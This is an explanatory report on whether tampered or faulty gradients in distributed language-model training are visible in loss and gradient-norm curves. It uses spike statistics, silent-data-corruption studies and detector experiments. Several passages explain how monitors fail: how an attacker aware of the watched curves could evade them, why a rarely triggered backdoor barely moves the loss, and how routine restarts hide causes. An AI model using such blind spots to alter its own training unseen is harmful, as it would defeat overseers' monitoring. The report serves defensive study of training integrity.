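# Tampered gradients that leave training loss and gradient norms looking normal

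## What do training sites exchange, and what do loss and gradient norm measure?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets in small steps. At each step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how the prediction error would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process, often hundreds of thousands of times.

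Training on one machine would be far too slow, so thousands of machines split each batch and exchange gradients over a network. Any change to a gradient in transit, whether malicious or accidental, also changes the model. Operators usually check for problems by watching the training loss and the gradient norm, but both can look normal while the gradients are wrong, largely because of what they measure.

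The exchange can now cross long distances. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 processors split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Microsoft wrote in *Infinite scale* (2025) that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any one facility, and described a dedicated optical network between its sites. By November 2026, Shilov had reported the same pressure on the largest clusters across the industry in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (2026).

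### One step across two sites

A worker is a machine, or a group of machines, that computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. In data parallelism, the standard arrangement, every worker holds a full copy of the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how each worker processes its own data and shares the resulting gradient. Averaging these gradients keeps the copies consistent.

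*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides the training step into phases. In the forward pass, a worker runs its text through the model and computes the loss. In the backward pass, it uses the loss to compute the gradient. A worker's whole share of the text rarely fits in memory at once, so the worker repeats both passes on smaller portions and adds up the gradients. The workers then combine their gradients, and every copy of the model makes the same weight update.

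A worker computes the loss before the exchange, so a gradient altered during the exchange can affect the loss only at later steps, through the weights.

NVIDIA's design combines the gradients from two sites in three stages. First, the machines within each site add up their gradients, and each ends up with one slice of the site's total. The sites then exchange slices and add them. Finally, the machines within each site share the finished slices so that every machine has the complete result. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, the gradient of a small model with 128 million weights takes up 256 megabytes at two bytes per value. At the same two bytes per value, a 340-billion-weight model produces about 680 gigabytes per step. For a training run of Meta's Llama, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one such exchange every 6.2 seconds. Operators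 reduce the gradient to a single number because there is too much data to read by eye.

A wrong value can enter at the chip that computes the gradient, on the network inside a site, on the line between sites, or on the way back, and how far the damage spreads depends on where it enters. In the common ring scheme that Avesani and colleagues describe, each machine adds its own values to a partial sum and passes it to a neighbour. An error in this summing phase enters the total that every machine receives, and the machines further along cannot separate one machine's contribution from the rest. An error in the later phase, when the machines pass around the finished totals, may reach only some copies of the model, whose weights then differ from those of the other copies.

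In systems that use DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind developed to save bandwidth, each site trains alone for many steps and then sends the change in its weights, instead of a gradient at every step. The system treats this change as if it were a gradient. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) adds a central synchronizer that merges contributions from whichever sites have reported. Each message covers many steps of training, and the gradient norm that a site logs at each step describes only its own local work.

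### Clipping and momentum

Most runs limit the size of the averaged gradient before using it to update the weights. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, a standard tool for clipping, computes one norm over the gradients of all the model's weights. If the norm exceeds a set limit, clipping scales the gradient down to that limit without changing its direction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a limit of 1.0.

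Take a model with only two weights and two sites:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from site A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.24 |
| Gradient from site B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.84 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.00 |
| After clipping at 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

With the simplest update rule and a step size of 0.1, the two weights would fall by 0.06 and 0.08. The K2-Horizon runs log the norm before clipping, so this step would appear on the curve as 2.0. A curve drawn after clipping could never rise above 1.0, so it would be almost useless as a warning.

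Real optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, also use a running average of past gradients, called momentum. K2-Horizon's optimizer, AdamW, keeps nine tenths of the old average at each step and adds one tenth of the new gradient. A disturbance in a single step therefore enters at a tenth of its size and then fades. Independent random errors largely cancel, settling at about 23% of their original size, but a constant bias builds up until the average contains nearly all of it after a few dozen steps. AdamW also rescales each weight's movement by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so even an accurate norm curve measures the gradient and only indirectly reflects the change in the model.

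### Who or what can make a gradient wrong

An in-transit attacker can read and alter messages on a tapped link between machines but controls none of the machines. On the long-distance link in NVIDIA's design, the attacker sees slices of each site's gradient total, but no individual worker's gradient and none of the training text. Other layouts expose more. K2-Horizon's runs, each on a single cluster, spread the weights across machines, so both weights and gradients cross the network at every step. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that network traffic carries parity checks or error-correcting codes. These catch random damage but involve no secret, so an attacker who rewrites a message can rewrite the code to match. Only cryptographic authentication of the link addresses this.

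A compromised worker is a machine inside the run that sends values chosen by an attacker. It sees its own data, the weights it works with and the combined result of each step. Theorists usually assume a more powerful attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, assume that bad workers know everything the honest ones compute and can send any message, while the set of bad workers stays fixed. This deliberately pessimistic assumption makes for strong proofs, but it probably overstates what one captured server would know. The worker cannot change other workers' gradients. In a plain average over N workers, a change to its own gradient moves the result by one Nth of that change, but averaging does not limit how large the change can be. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule meant to limit the influence of a few bad workers,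 such as taking the median of each entry.

Engineers call the main kind of accidental fault silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result and gives no failure signal. Ma and colleagues trace most cases in large runs to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear, and cite Meta's report of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) list what error-correcting memory misses: errors during computation, errors on unprotected communication paths, and memory errors of three or more flipped bits. They also relay a warning from ByteDance that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update at every worker. Their own experiments ran on a single processor, so for the spread between machines they rely on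 ByteDance's account and on the fact that every worker applies the same average.

Some corruption causes a loss spike, a sudden rise in training loss above its recent level. A silent fault, in the narrower sense, triggers no alarm and leaves the loss falling as usual. Finding one by comparing two machines is hard because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. This disagreement between two correct computations is called the noise floor. Ma and colleagues removed it by forcing every machine to execute its instructions in the same order, so they could attribute any difference to a fault.

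Karimireddy and colleagues call both malicious and malfunctioning workers "Byzantine", the field's term for a participant that may send anything. This is reasonable for a worst-case proof, but detecting faults and detecting attackers are quite different problems for monitoring. Unlike a fault, an attacker who knows which curves the operators watch can take them into account, so evidence that a curve catches faults is only weak evidence that it catches attackers.

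### What the curves leave out

The training loss is the model's average prediction error on the current batch of training data. For each token, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on batches of 4,096 sequences, about 33.5 million tokens, and its loss was near 0.9 late in the first phase of training.

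Suppose the model has acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and that the trigger occurs by chance in one training sequence in a million. At K2-Horizon's batch size, the trigger would appear about once every 244 steps. Suppose it ruins the model's predictions over the whole sequence and raises the error there by 5, a huge amount. The batch average then rises by 5/4,096, or 0.0012, for one step, which is about a tenth of the run's usual fluctuation. If the behaviour affects only a hundred tokens, the rise is 0.000015. A trigger that somebody invented for the backdoor may never occur in the training text, and then it adds nothing to the loss, however bad the behaviour is.

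This argument covers only changes that leave ordinary predictions alone. An alteration that also damages predictions on common text would raise the loss. The arithmetic also doesn't show that anyone can install a backdoor through altered gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as separate from the attacks they study, which aim to make the model worse overall, so results in that line of work mostly concern damage that could in principle show up in a loss curve. Still, some operators rely heavily on the loss. K2-Horizon's automatic monitor checks only the training loss and rewinds the run when the loss deviates far enough.

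The gradient norm measures a gradient's length but not its direction. In the two-weight example, the average was (1.2, 1.6), with norm 2.0. The gradient (1.6, 1.2) also has norm 2.0, and so does (−1.2, −1.6), which would push both weights in the opposite direction from the average. All three would produce the same point on the gradient norm curve. With two weights, the gradients of a given length form a circle, and with 340 billion weights, gradients of the same length can differ in direction in vastly more ways.

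Even the length is a mixture. Gradient noise is the difference between a gradient computed on one batch and the average over all the data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) writes G for the full gradient and Σ for the covariance of the gradients of single examples, which measures how much they scatter. If a batch holds B independent examples, the expected squared norm of its gradient is

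‖G‖² + tr(Σ)/B,

where tr(Σ) is the scatter summed over all weights. The noise averages to zero as a vector, but its squared length does not, so it always adds to the norm. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) turns this to use: it compares norms at batch sizes of 1 and 64 and works out the noise from the gap. For someone reading a log the effect is less welcome. If ‖G‖² is 1 and the noise term is 3, the logged norm sits around 2, and most of its square has nothing to do with the direction in which the model needs to move.

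The usual curves show the run as a whole. The software measures the norm of the combined gradient because clipping acts on that gradient. Loss is first computed on each worker. In *Calculating Training Loss in DDP*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, the user Alec-Stashevsky asked how to report loss across machines. The answer was that the software averages gradients but not losses, so a run-wide figure requires an extra step to gather them. A compromised worker can thus misreport its own loss as freely as its gradient. Averaging then hides each worker's contribution. If site A had sent (3.0, 0.0) and site B (−0.6, 3.2), which point in quite different directions, the average would again have been (1.2, 1.6) and the logged norm 2.0.

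## How much do loss and gradient norm fluctuate in a healthy large run?

An altered gradient is visible in the loss or gradient norm only if it moves them more than ordinary training does, and both can fluctuate a lot in ordinary large-scale training. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion weights, is unusually well documented because its developers released the training logs in November 2026 and counted the spikes in them. The run had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps, on different mixtures of data. "Healthy" here means that the run finished and produced a competitive model, which does not prove that every gradient was correct.

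### The spike detector and the loss monitor

*K2-Horizon* scores each step with a formula from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the same team's earlier 70-billion-weight model. The baseline is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. The median distance between the losses in that window and their baseline is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The score is

z = (loss − baseline) / (1.4826 × MAD).

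The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the losses follow a normal distribution. A score of 3 means the loss is three typical fluctuations above its recent level. A few extreme values hardly change a median, so a spike does not inflate the denominator used to score it. A score above 5 counts as a spike, and a spike episode ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

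In one phase 1 episode, the loss jumped from a baseline of 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. The jump scored about 15, meaning it was about 15 times the size of a typical fluctuation. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, a little over 1% of the loss.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, a value above 5 would occur about once in 3.5 million steps, or about 0.13 times in this run's 450,000 steps. The path that led to the final model contains 154 episodes, more than a thousand times that number, and an episode can include several steps above 5.

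Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that most values lie close together but extreme ones occur far more often than you would expect from the ordinary scatter. The median phase 1 episode peaked at a score of about 17, and the largest reached about 950. The most likely explanation is a mixture of everyday noise from different batches and occasional episodes of unstable training. Whether or not that is right, an operator can't work out a false-alarm rate from the everyday noise. To keep false alarms rare, the operator has to set the threshold far above that noise, and smaller changes then don't trigger an alarm.

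The team used the z-score to analyse the logs and a simpler program to monitor the run itself. Every 30 minutes, the program checked the last 35 minutes of losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it rolled the run back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. A looser test, which looked for five consecutive steps above 0.95 with at least one above 0.99, only sent a notification.

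The two restart limits are roughly 7 and 26 typical fluctuations above the phase 1 baseline of 0.89. The jump to 1.07 would have triggered neither, because it lasted one step. A lasting rise of four fluctuations would probably not have triggered them either, though an engineer looking at the curve would almost certainly have noticed it. The limits are fixed loss values, and *K2-Horizon* notes that operators must reset them when the loss range shifts. The ordinary loss in phase 2 was about 1.0, so these limits could only have suited phase 1.

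### How often the loss spiked

The run saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint, and a rollback goes further back. Either way, the steps after the checkpoint become a discarded branch, and the steps that remain form the accepted path to the final model. The K2 team counted spike episodes on both for all six models:

| Run | Steps | Episodes on the accepted path | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
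|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 |

Of the largest model's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode, and the largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. Most episodes were minor. Half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, and training continued. In one severe episode, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team rolled back about 2,500 steps, and the loss did not spike when they trained through the same stretch again.

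Spike counts differ so much between the smaller models that it's hard to say what a normal number would be. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches at every step, yet one had 225 accepted episodes and the other 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and had 403 and 100 episodes. The text alone therefore can't explain the spikes, and an operator can't use one model's count as the expected count for another.

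The timing of spikes also varies. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority came in the first 40% of training. The 375B model had 49% of its phase 1 episodes and 62% of its phase 2 episodes in the first 40% of the phase. The K2 team suspects that the difference comes from the learning rate, which scales the size of each weight change. K2-V2 lowered it gradually, while most K2-Horizon runs held it at its peak. The 0.9B model, the only one of the six to lower it during this stage, had 91% of its episodes in the first 40%, which fits the explanation, although this model was also by far the smallest. A late spike would have stood out more in K2-V2's log than in K2-Horizon's, where it would have looked routine.

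Some large runs are much calmer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another large open model, shows the unsmoothed loss at every step and reports a single isolated spike. Its developers don't appear to have used the z-score, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but large runs clearly don't always have frequent spikes.

### How little warning the gradient norm gives

The K2 team tested whether a high gradient norm predicts a loss spike. They modelled the chance of a spike starting at a given step from the norms at earlier steps, controlling for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike or restart. Norms from the previous ten steps clearly predicted spikes, but norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2 for each standard deviation that the log norm in the previous ten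 steps was above its usual level.

Even the signal in the last ten steps has little practical value. On the accepted path of phase 1, an episode began at about one step in 2,500. When the norm is two standard deviations up, the factor of 1.9 applies twice, which raises the chance to roughly one in 700. An alarm at that level would therefore nearly always be false. The team also warns that a rise so close to the spike may be part of the spike.

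Clipping is no better as a sign of tampering, because even in this healthy run it occurred on about 1.5% of the steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, or more than 4,300 steps in total.

The typical gradient norm also changes during training. In *K2-V2* it drifted upwards, peaked about halfway through and then declined, whereas norms more commonly rise towards the end. *K2-V2* gives no settled explanation for the decline.

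Part of such drift can come from noise alone. In the earlier example, where noise made up three quarters of the squared norm, doubling the batch would lower the norm from about 2 to about 1.6 without any change in the model or the full gradient. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026), a system that adjusts the batch size during training, uses the ratio tr(Σ)/‖G‖², called the gradient noise scale, as a proxy for the largest batch size that is still efficient. That batch size typically grows during training. If the ratio grows while the full gradient's norm stays the same, the measured norm rises at a fixed batch size. A limit on the norm that suits one month of a run may therefore be wrong for the next.

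### Why healthy runs spike

Several mechanisms can cause a spike without tampering, and hardware faults can cause more. One mechanism comes from Adam, the method AdamW builds on, which divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed how this average can lag behind the current gradients. While gradients are small, the average shrinks and the steps grow, until they are too large for the curvature (how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move). Each step then overshoots and the gradients start to grow. The average still consists mostly of old, small values, so it keeps shrinking for a while and the loss rises sharply. Once the large gradients dominate the average, the steps shrink and the loss recovers.

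Bai and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs in a problem with a single weight and found matching behaviour in models of up to 187 million weights. In the largest model, discounting older gradients faster in the average reduced the number of spikes. K2-Horizon already discounted them faster than the usual default and still had hundreds of spikes, so this remedy is at best partial at its scale. The experiments also suggest why the usual norm curve gives little warning of a spike. Before one spike, gradients shrank in some layers, and a single norm for the whole model can hide such a change.

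Rounding is another cause. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) studies the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so a shared upward drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But training software usually stores these scores in a 16-bit format with few significant digits. Near 300, this format can represent only even numbers, so it can't preserve the difference between scores of 300 and 301.

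In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude while the loss looked normal, and then the loss rose and did not recover. Models with 28 million weights failed earliest at the lowest precision and stayed stable at 32 bits. Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate above normal values to provoke the failures in small models, and they caution that the results may not carry over to large runs.

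Teams that investigated spikes in their own runs found several causes. *InfiX-V1* (2026) attributes most of its spikes to low numerical precision and extreme values inside the network. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as one token repeated through a whole sequence. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), an overview of the theory, lists several proposed mechanisms and calls it an open question which of them explains the spikes in large runs.

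Older evidence already showed that bad data alone could not explain the spikes. Google's PaLM team handled spikes in 2022 by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping some batches. When they trained on those batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batches that set off a spike in their small models only delayed the next one.

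In phase 1 of the 375B run, the loss jumped near step 199,555, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked again there or within the next few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but similar trouble appeared about a thousand steps later. There, the run resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint before rolling back further helped. An outside disturbance to a single step would probably have disappeared on the first replay, so the repetition suggests that the cause was the saved weights and optimizer state in combination with the batches that followed.

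### Does the noise give cover?

The 375B run had 376 spike episodes, counting both the accepted path and the discarded branches, so one more caused by a tampered gradient might attract no attention. The standard response was to resume from the latest checkpoint, and an engineer stepped in when the same checkpoint kept failing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an automatic response that rolls training back a short way and temporarily changes how the model assigns text to its internal components. Neither response requires anyone to find out what caused a spike.

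A restart also discards every weight change since the checkpoint, including any that came from a tampered gradient. So a routine restart can undo the effect of tampering while hiding what caused the spike. The effect remains if the gradient was altered before the checkpoint, or if the spike was too small to cause a restart.

Some teams do investigate. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that its developers located the main instabilities through detailed measurements of the optimizer and individual parts of the model. The developers of Mellum2 even traced faint periodic dips in the loss, 16 in each training phase, to duplicated documents. A team that investigates a harmless dip would probably also investigate an unexplained rise. However, these investigations mostly concerned recurring patterns, and an isolated spike gives engineers much less evidence.

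Everyday fluctuation is less likely to hide a lasting change that is too small to cause a spike, because averaging over many steps reduces the noise. If the fluctuations at different steps are independent, averaging over n steps divides their typical size by the square root of n. A fluctuation of 0.012 falls to 0.0012 over 100 steps and to 0.00012 over 10,000. A lasting rise of 0.001 in the loss is a twelfth of the typical fluctuation at any one step, but about eight times the noise left after averaging over 10,000 steps.

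A single step at a loss of 5.4 raises the average of 10,000 steps by 0.00045, several times the noise that remains after averaging, so the analysis has to exclude spikes or use a median. The healthy loss also falls as the model learns, from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at the end of phase 2, or about 0.0016 per 10,000 steps. Tampering that raised the loss by 0.001 would look like slightly slower learning to anyone who didn't know how fast the loss should have fallen.

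Averaging also does little to reveal rare effects. The backdoor in the earlier example raised the loss by 0.0012 at one step in 244, which is an average increase of 0.000005 per step. Even after averaging the loss over all 450,000 steps, the remaining noise would be more than three times as large as that increase.

Comparing two runs on identical data removes much more of the noise, because most of the fluctuation probably comes from the text in each batch. If the average losses of single sequences have a standard deviation of about 0.8, which is plausible for a mixture of code, mathematics and web pages, the average over a batch of 4,096 has a standard deviation of 0.8/√4,096, or about 0.012. Two runs trained on the same batch share this part of the fluctuation, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels it. If the two losses have a correlation of ρ and each has a standard deviation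 of σ, their difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.012 shrinks to 0.0017 before any averaging. The K2 team replayed many stretches of training but did not measure how far two ordinary replays differ, so the actual reduction for this run is unknown.

Smaller models can show how fast a large model's loss should fall. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes, each for a length of time suited to its size. From each loss curve they subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, then divided by what remained at the end of training. The resulting curves nearly coincided. When the learning rate fell towards zero, the curves for different sizes differed by less than repeated runs of one model with different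 random starting points, for up to the last half of training. The models were small, with 10 to 80 million weights in the main experiments, and were trained on images and chess games.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang et al., 2025) used the same idea to monitor language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. In the 1.8-billion-weight run, the smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but it had begun to diverge from the curve of a 500-million-weight model at about 60%, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines. The timing led the team to a numerical error in the loss calculation that appeared only when the machines processed the text in portions of certain sizes. After they fixed it, the run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

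The method depends on a suitable reference. The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues chose the scale that best matched the smaller model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. A disturbance in that period could distort the match. Healthy runs can also drift from the reference. In the longest-trained group, the larger models improved more than expected on their training data late in the run, while their results on unseen text followed the expected path.

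*K2-Horizon* extends the finding to larger models. The normalized curves of its 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models nearly coincide, even without smoothing. The 375B model is not included because it followed a different data schedule, so the run with the most rollbacks for its length had no such reference. By Bergsma and colleagues' estimate, a companion run with a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the training text would have needed about a hundredth of the computation.

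All of these comparisons assume that the loss responds to the change, but a model's behaviour on tests can change sharply with no sign of it in the loss curve. At one checkpoint in a later training stage of K2-Horizon's 3.7B model, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and the score on the school-mathematics test GSM8K fell by about 15. The loss did not spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The model may not have lost any ability, because a change in how it writes its answers can also lower a score. *K2-V2* attributes its own unsteady GSM8K results partly to answers that the scoring software could not read.

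## How often do accidental faults leave both curves looking normal?

Defective chips and software bugs produce wrong gradients without an attacker, so they can be used to test whether the loss and gradient-norm curves reveal such errors. In ByteDance's production training, most confirmed hardware faults caused no visible failure. In controlled experiments, the loss stayed close to normal in many cases, but some faults produced very large gradient norms and a few ruined the model.

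### Hardware faults in production

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It describes a system that checks a sample of the calculations on each GPU, the chip that does most of the computing in training, and repeats suspicious ones to confirm an error. In 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training jobs, the system found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Three incidents caused an observable failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number, and the other 15 (83%) caused none.

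At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Google of one every week or two for its Gemini models. The rate at ByteDance fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second.

The 83% is a rough figure. With 18 incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 96%, even if repeated faults on the same GPU are treated as independent. The system also lets engineers roll the run back as soon as it confirms a fault, which may have stopped some silent faults before they affected the loss. "Silent" here means that no failure was visible, which is a looser standard than a loss and a gradient norm that match those of a fault-free run. One incident, on a job with about 10,000 GPUs, was not silent and produced clear spikes in both curves.

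Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a higher share of visible faults at the same company in *SDCs in the Wild*. Of 23 GPUs with confirmed defects, 13 were found because they disrupted a training job, and the other 10 were found by stress tests. However, a GPU that never disrupts a job can enter this sample only if a test catches it, and ByteDance found that synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. The sample therefore probably overstates how often faults become visible.

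Even a defective GPU usually gives correct results. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss diverged in one run. Across Zheng and colleagues' GPUs, the share of replays that reproduced an error ranged from 100% to one in 100 million.

In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Six had loss spikes, and the later spikes came at different steps from the first ones. K2-Horizon's replays, by contrast, kept failing near the same step. A spike that moves or disappears between replays is a reason to suspect the hardware, although rounding can also make ordinary replays differ slightly.

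Zheng and colleagues also deliberately changed 10% of the values in a run's tensors (the arrays of numbers it computes with) by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed from an unaltered run's by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. A lasting change of 5% would still be visible in a run as steady as K2-Horizon's, where it would be almost four times the typical fluctuation. In a separate test on defective GPUs, wrong values appeared in the tensors well before the loss began to differ.

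Comparing losses between runs works only if everything else is the same. When the team repeated a job on 128 GPUs instead of 64, the loss changed more than it did with a faulty GPU in the original set-up.

### Fifteen faulty machines, compared step by step

Production records rarely show what a run would have done without the fault. Ma and colleagues could measure this because a cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its stress tests. Some of these machines had been healthy before they were used for training. The team paired each of the 15 with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at once, with every instruction in a fixed order to rule out rounding differences.

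The first comparison tested individual parts of the model, namely attention, which moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After each part, the team replaced the faulty machine's output with the correct one so errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. In the forward pass through attention, the worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong, while ten of the twelve got fewer than one in 10,000 wrong. The errors often came in bursts, with long correct stretches between them.

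Some wrong values were off by factors of more than 100. These ratios can exaggerate the damage, because a small absolute error is a large relative error when the correct value is close to zero.

The second comparison covered the whole gradient of a model with about 8 billion weights. After each step, the team copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one, so both started the next step from the same point. If g is the correct gradient and g′ the faulty one, the relative error is

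‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖.

Over 2,500 steps, the largest relative error on any machine was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error stayed below 2%. An error of 5.1% can change the gradient norm by at most 5.1%, and averaging across many workers would dilute one machine's error further.

For the third comparison, Ma and colleagues stopped correcting the faulty machines and let the errors accumulate for 2,500 steps. They report that the training loss was nearly identical to the healthy machine's in all 15 cases, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The firmer evidence for the gradient norm is the 5.1% limit from the previous test, which holds when both machines start from the same weights.

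### Why the weights drifted at similar rates

The machines' error rates differed by many orders of magnitude, but on most of them the weights drifted from the healthy machine's at similar speeds. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and its weights matched the healthy machine's exactly. Then a fault occurred and its weights quickly began to drift.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss surface probably drives the drift more than the faults do. A fault changes the weights slightly, which changes the next gradient and moves the weights further from those of a fault-free run. The difference can then grow without any more faults. A useful control would be a healthy run with a single value changed by one rounding error. If its weights drifted just as fast as those in the faulty runs, the explanation would be hard to doubt.

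*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* studied real faulty hardware and found that a fault's impact correlates strongly with how stable training is and with the region of the loss surface the run is in.

If this reading is right, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how serious a fault was. A single harmless rounding difference could leave the weights about as far from those of a correct run as a long series of errors could.

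### Fine-tuning runs that failed

The same machines produced more visible failures in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models scored about as well as the one trained on the healthy machine, even where they chose different answers.

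For comparison, the team also trained a model on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order. On most tasks, changing the order altered more answers than a fault did. But on the science questions, the run on one faulty machine disagreed with the original on 21.5% of answers, compared with 14.6% for the reordered run.

On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, several faulty machines had clear loss spikes. Most came in the middle of training, and the models recovered. On the machine labelled Node 6, a spike came near the end, and the finished model got every test question wrong. The healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and the original model scored 56.3% without fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored above zero, so the Node 6 model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Node 6 also had zero accuracy on RACE, another reading task.

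Node 6's gradient error never exceeded 0.4% in the earlier tests, so it would have looked harmless there. Node 10 produced far more wrong values, but its loss matched the healthy machine's in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A fault's size in one training job therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage it will do in another.

The pretraining runs were also short, at about 2.6 billion tokens. Ma and colleagues suggest that the same faults might have caused spikes in a longer run or a larger model. But each faulty machine did all the computation for its model, so the effects were larger than they would be in a run that also used thousands of healthy machines.

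### Faults that fade and faults that last

Real faults come and go unpredictably, so other researchers inject artificial ones at chosen places. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the 16-bit numbers that enter matrix multiplications, in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Over 1,000 steps, flips in the exponent bits, which set a number's rough size, could raise the loss or produce invalid values. Flips in the remaining bits, which set the sign and digits, made no noticeable difference.

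The effects of faults in the forward pass mostly faded. The training loss sometimes jumped but immediately returned to its earlier level. Faults in the backward pass did more lasting harm because they corrupted the gradient directly. In some of these runs, the gradient norm rose from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few it became infinite. Yet the weights changed in every run, including many with no measurable rise in loss.

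The damage also depended on how often faults occurred. With one damaging type of fault at every step, the loss on held-out text was 7.38 after 1,000 steps, compared with 4.30 in healthy runs. The loss was 4.77 with a fault at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand. These rates are far higher than those reported for production systems, so rare faults of this type could easily go unnoticed in the loss.

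When the gradient norm is infinite, clipping sets the entire gradient to zero, because the software scales the gradient by the clipping limit divided by the norm. The optimizer then moves the weights by momentum alone. In a run with many workers, one infinite value could therefore discard every worker's gradient for that step. A curve of the norm before clipping would show the problem, while a curve of the norm after clipping would drop to zero.

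Altenbernd and colleagues' detector watches the size of the weight changes that AdamW makes. A sudden jump from one step to the next raises an alarm, and a simultaneous jump in the gradient norm makes the detector more sensitive. The software then computes the step again. The table gives the average loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps:

| Weights | No faults | Faults | Faults, with detection and recomputation |
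|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by roughly 1% and raised no false alarms in the healthy runs. But the test favoured the detector, because the team injected faults where they had the most pronounced effects and switched them off during recomputation, so a second attempt always gave the right answer.

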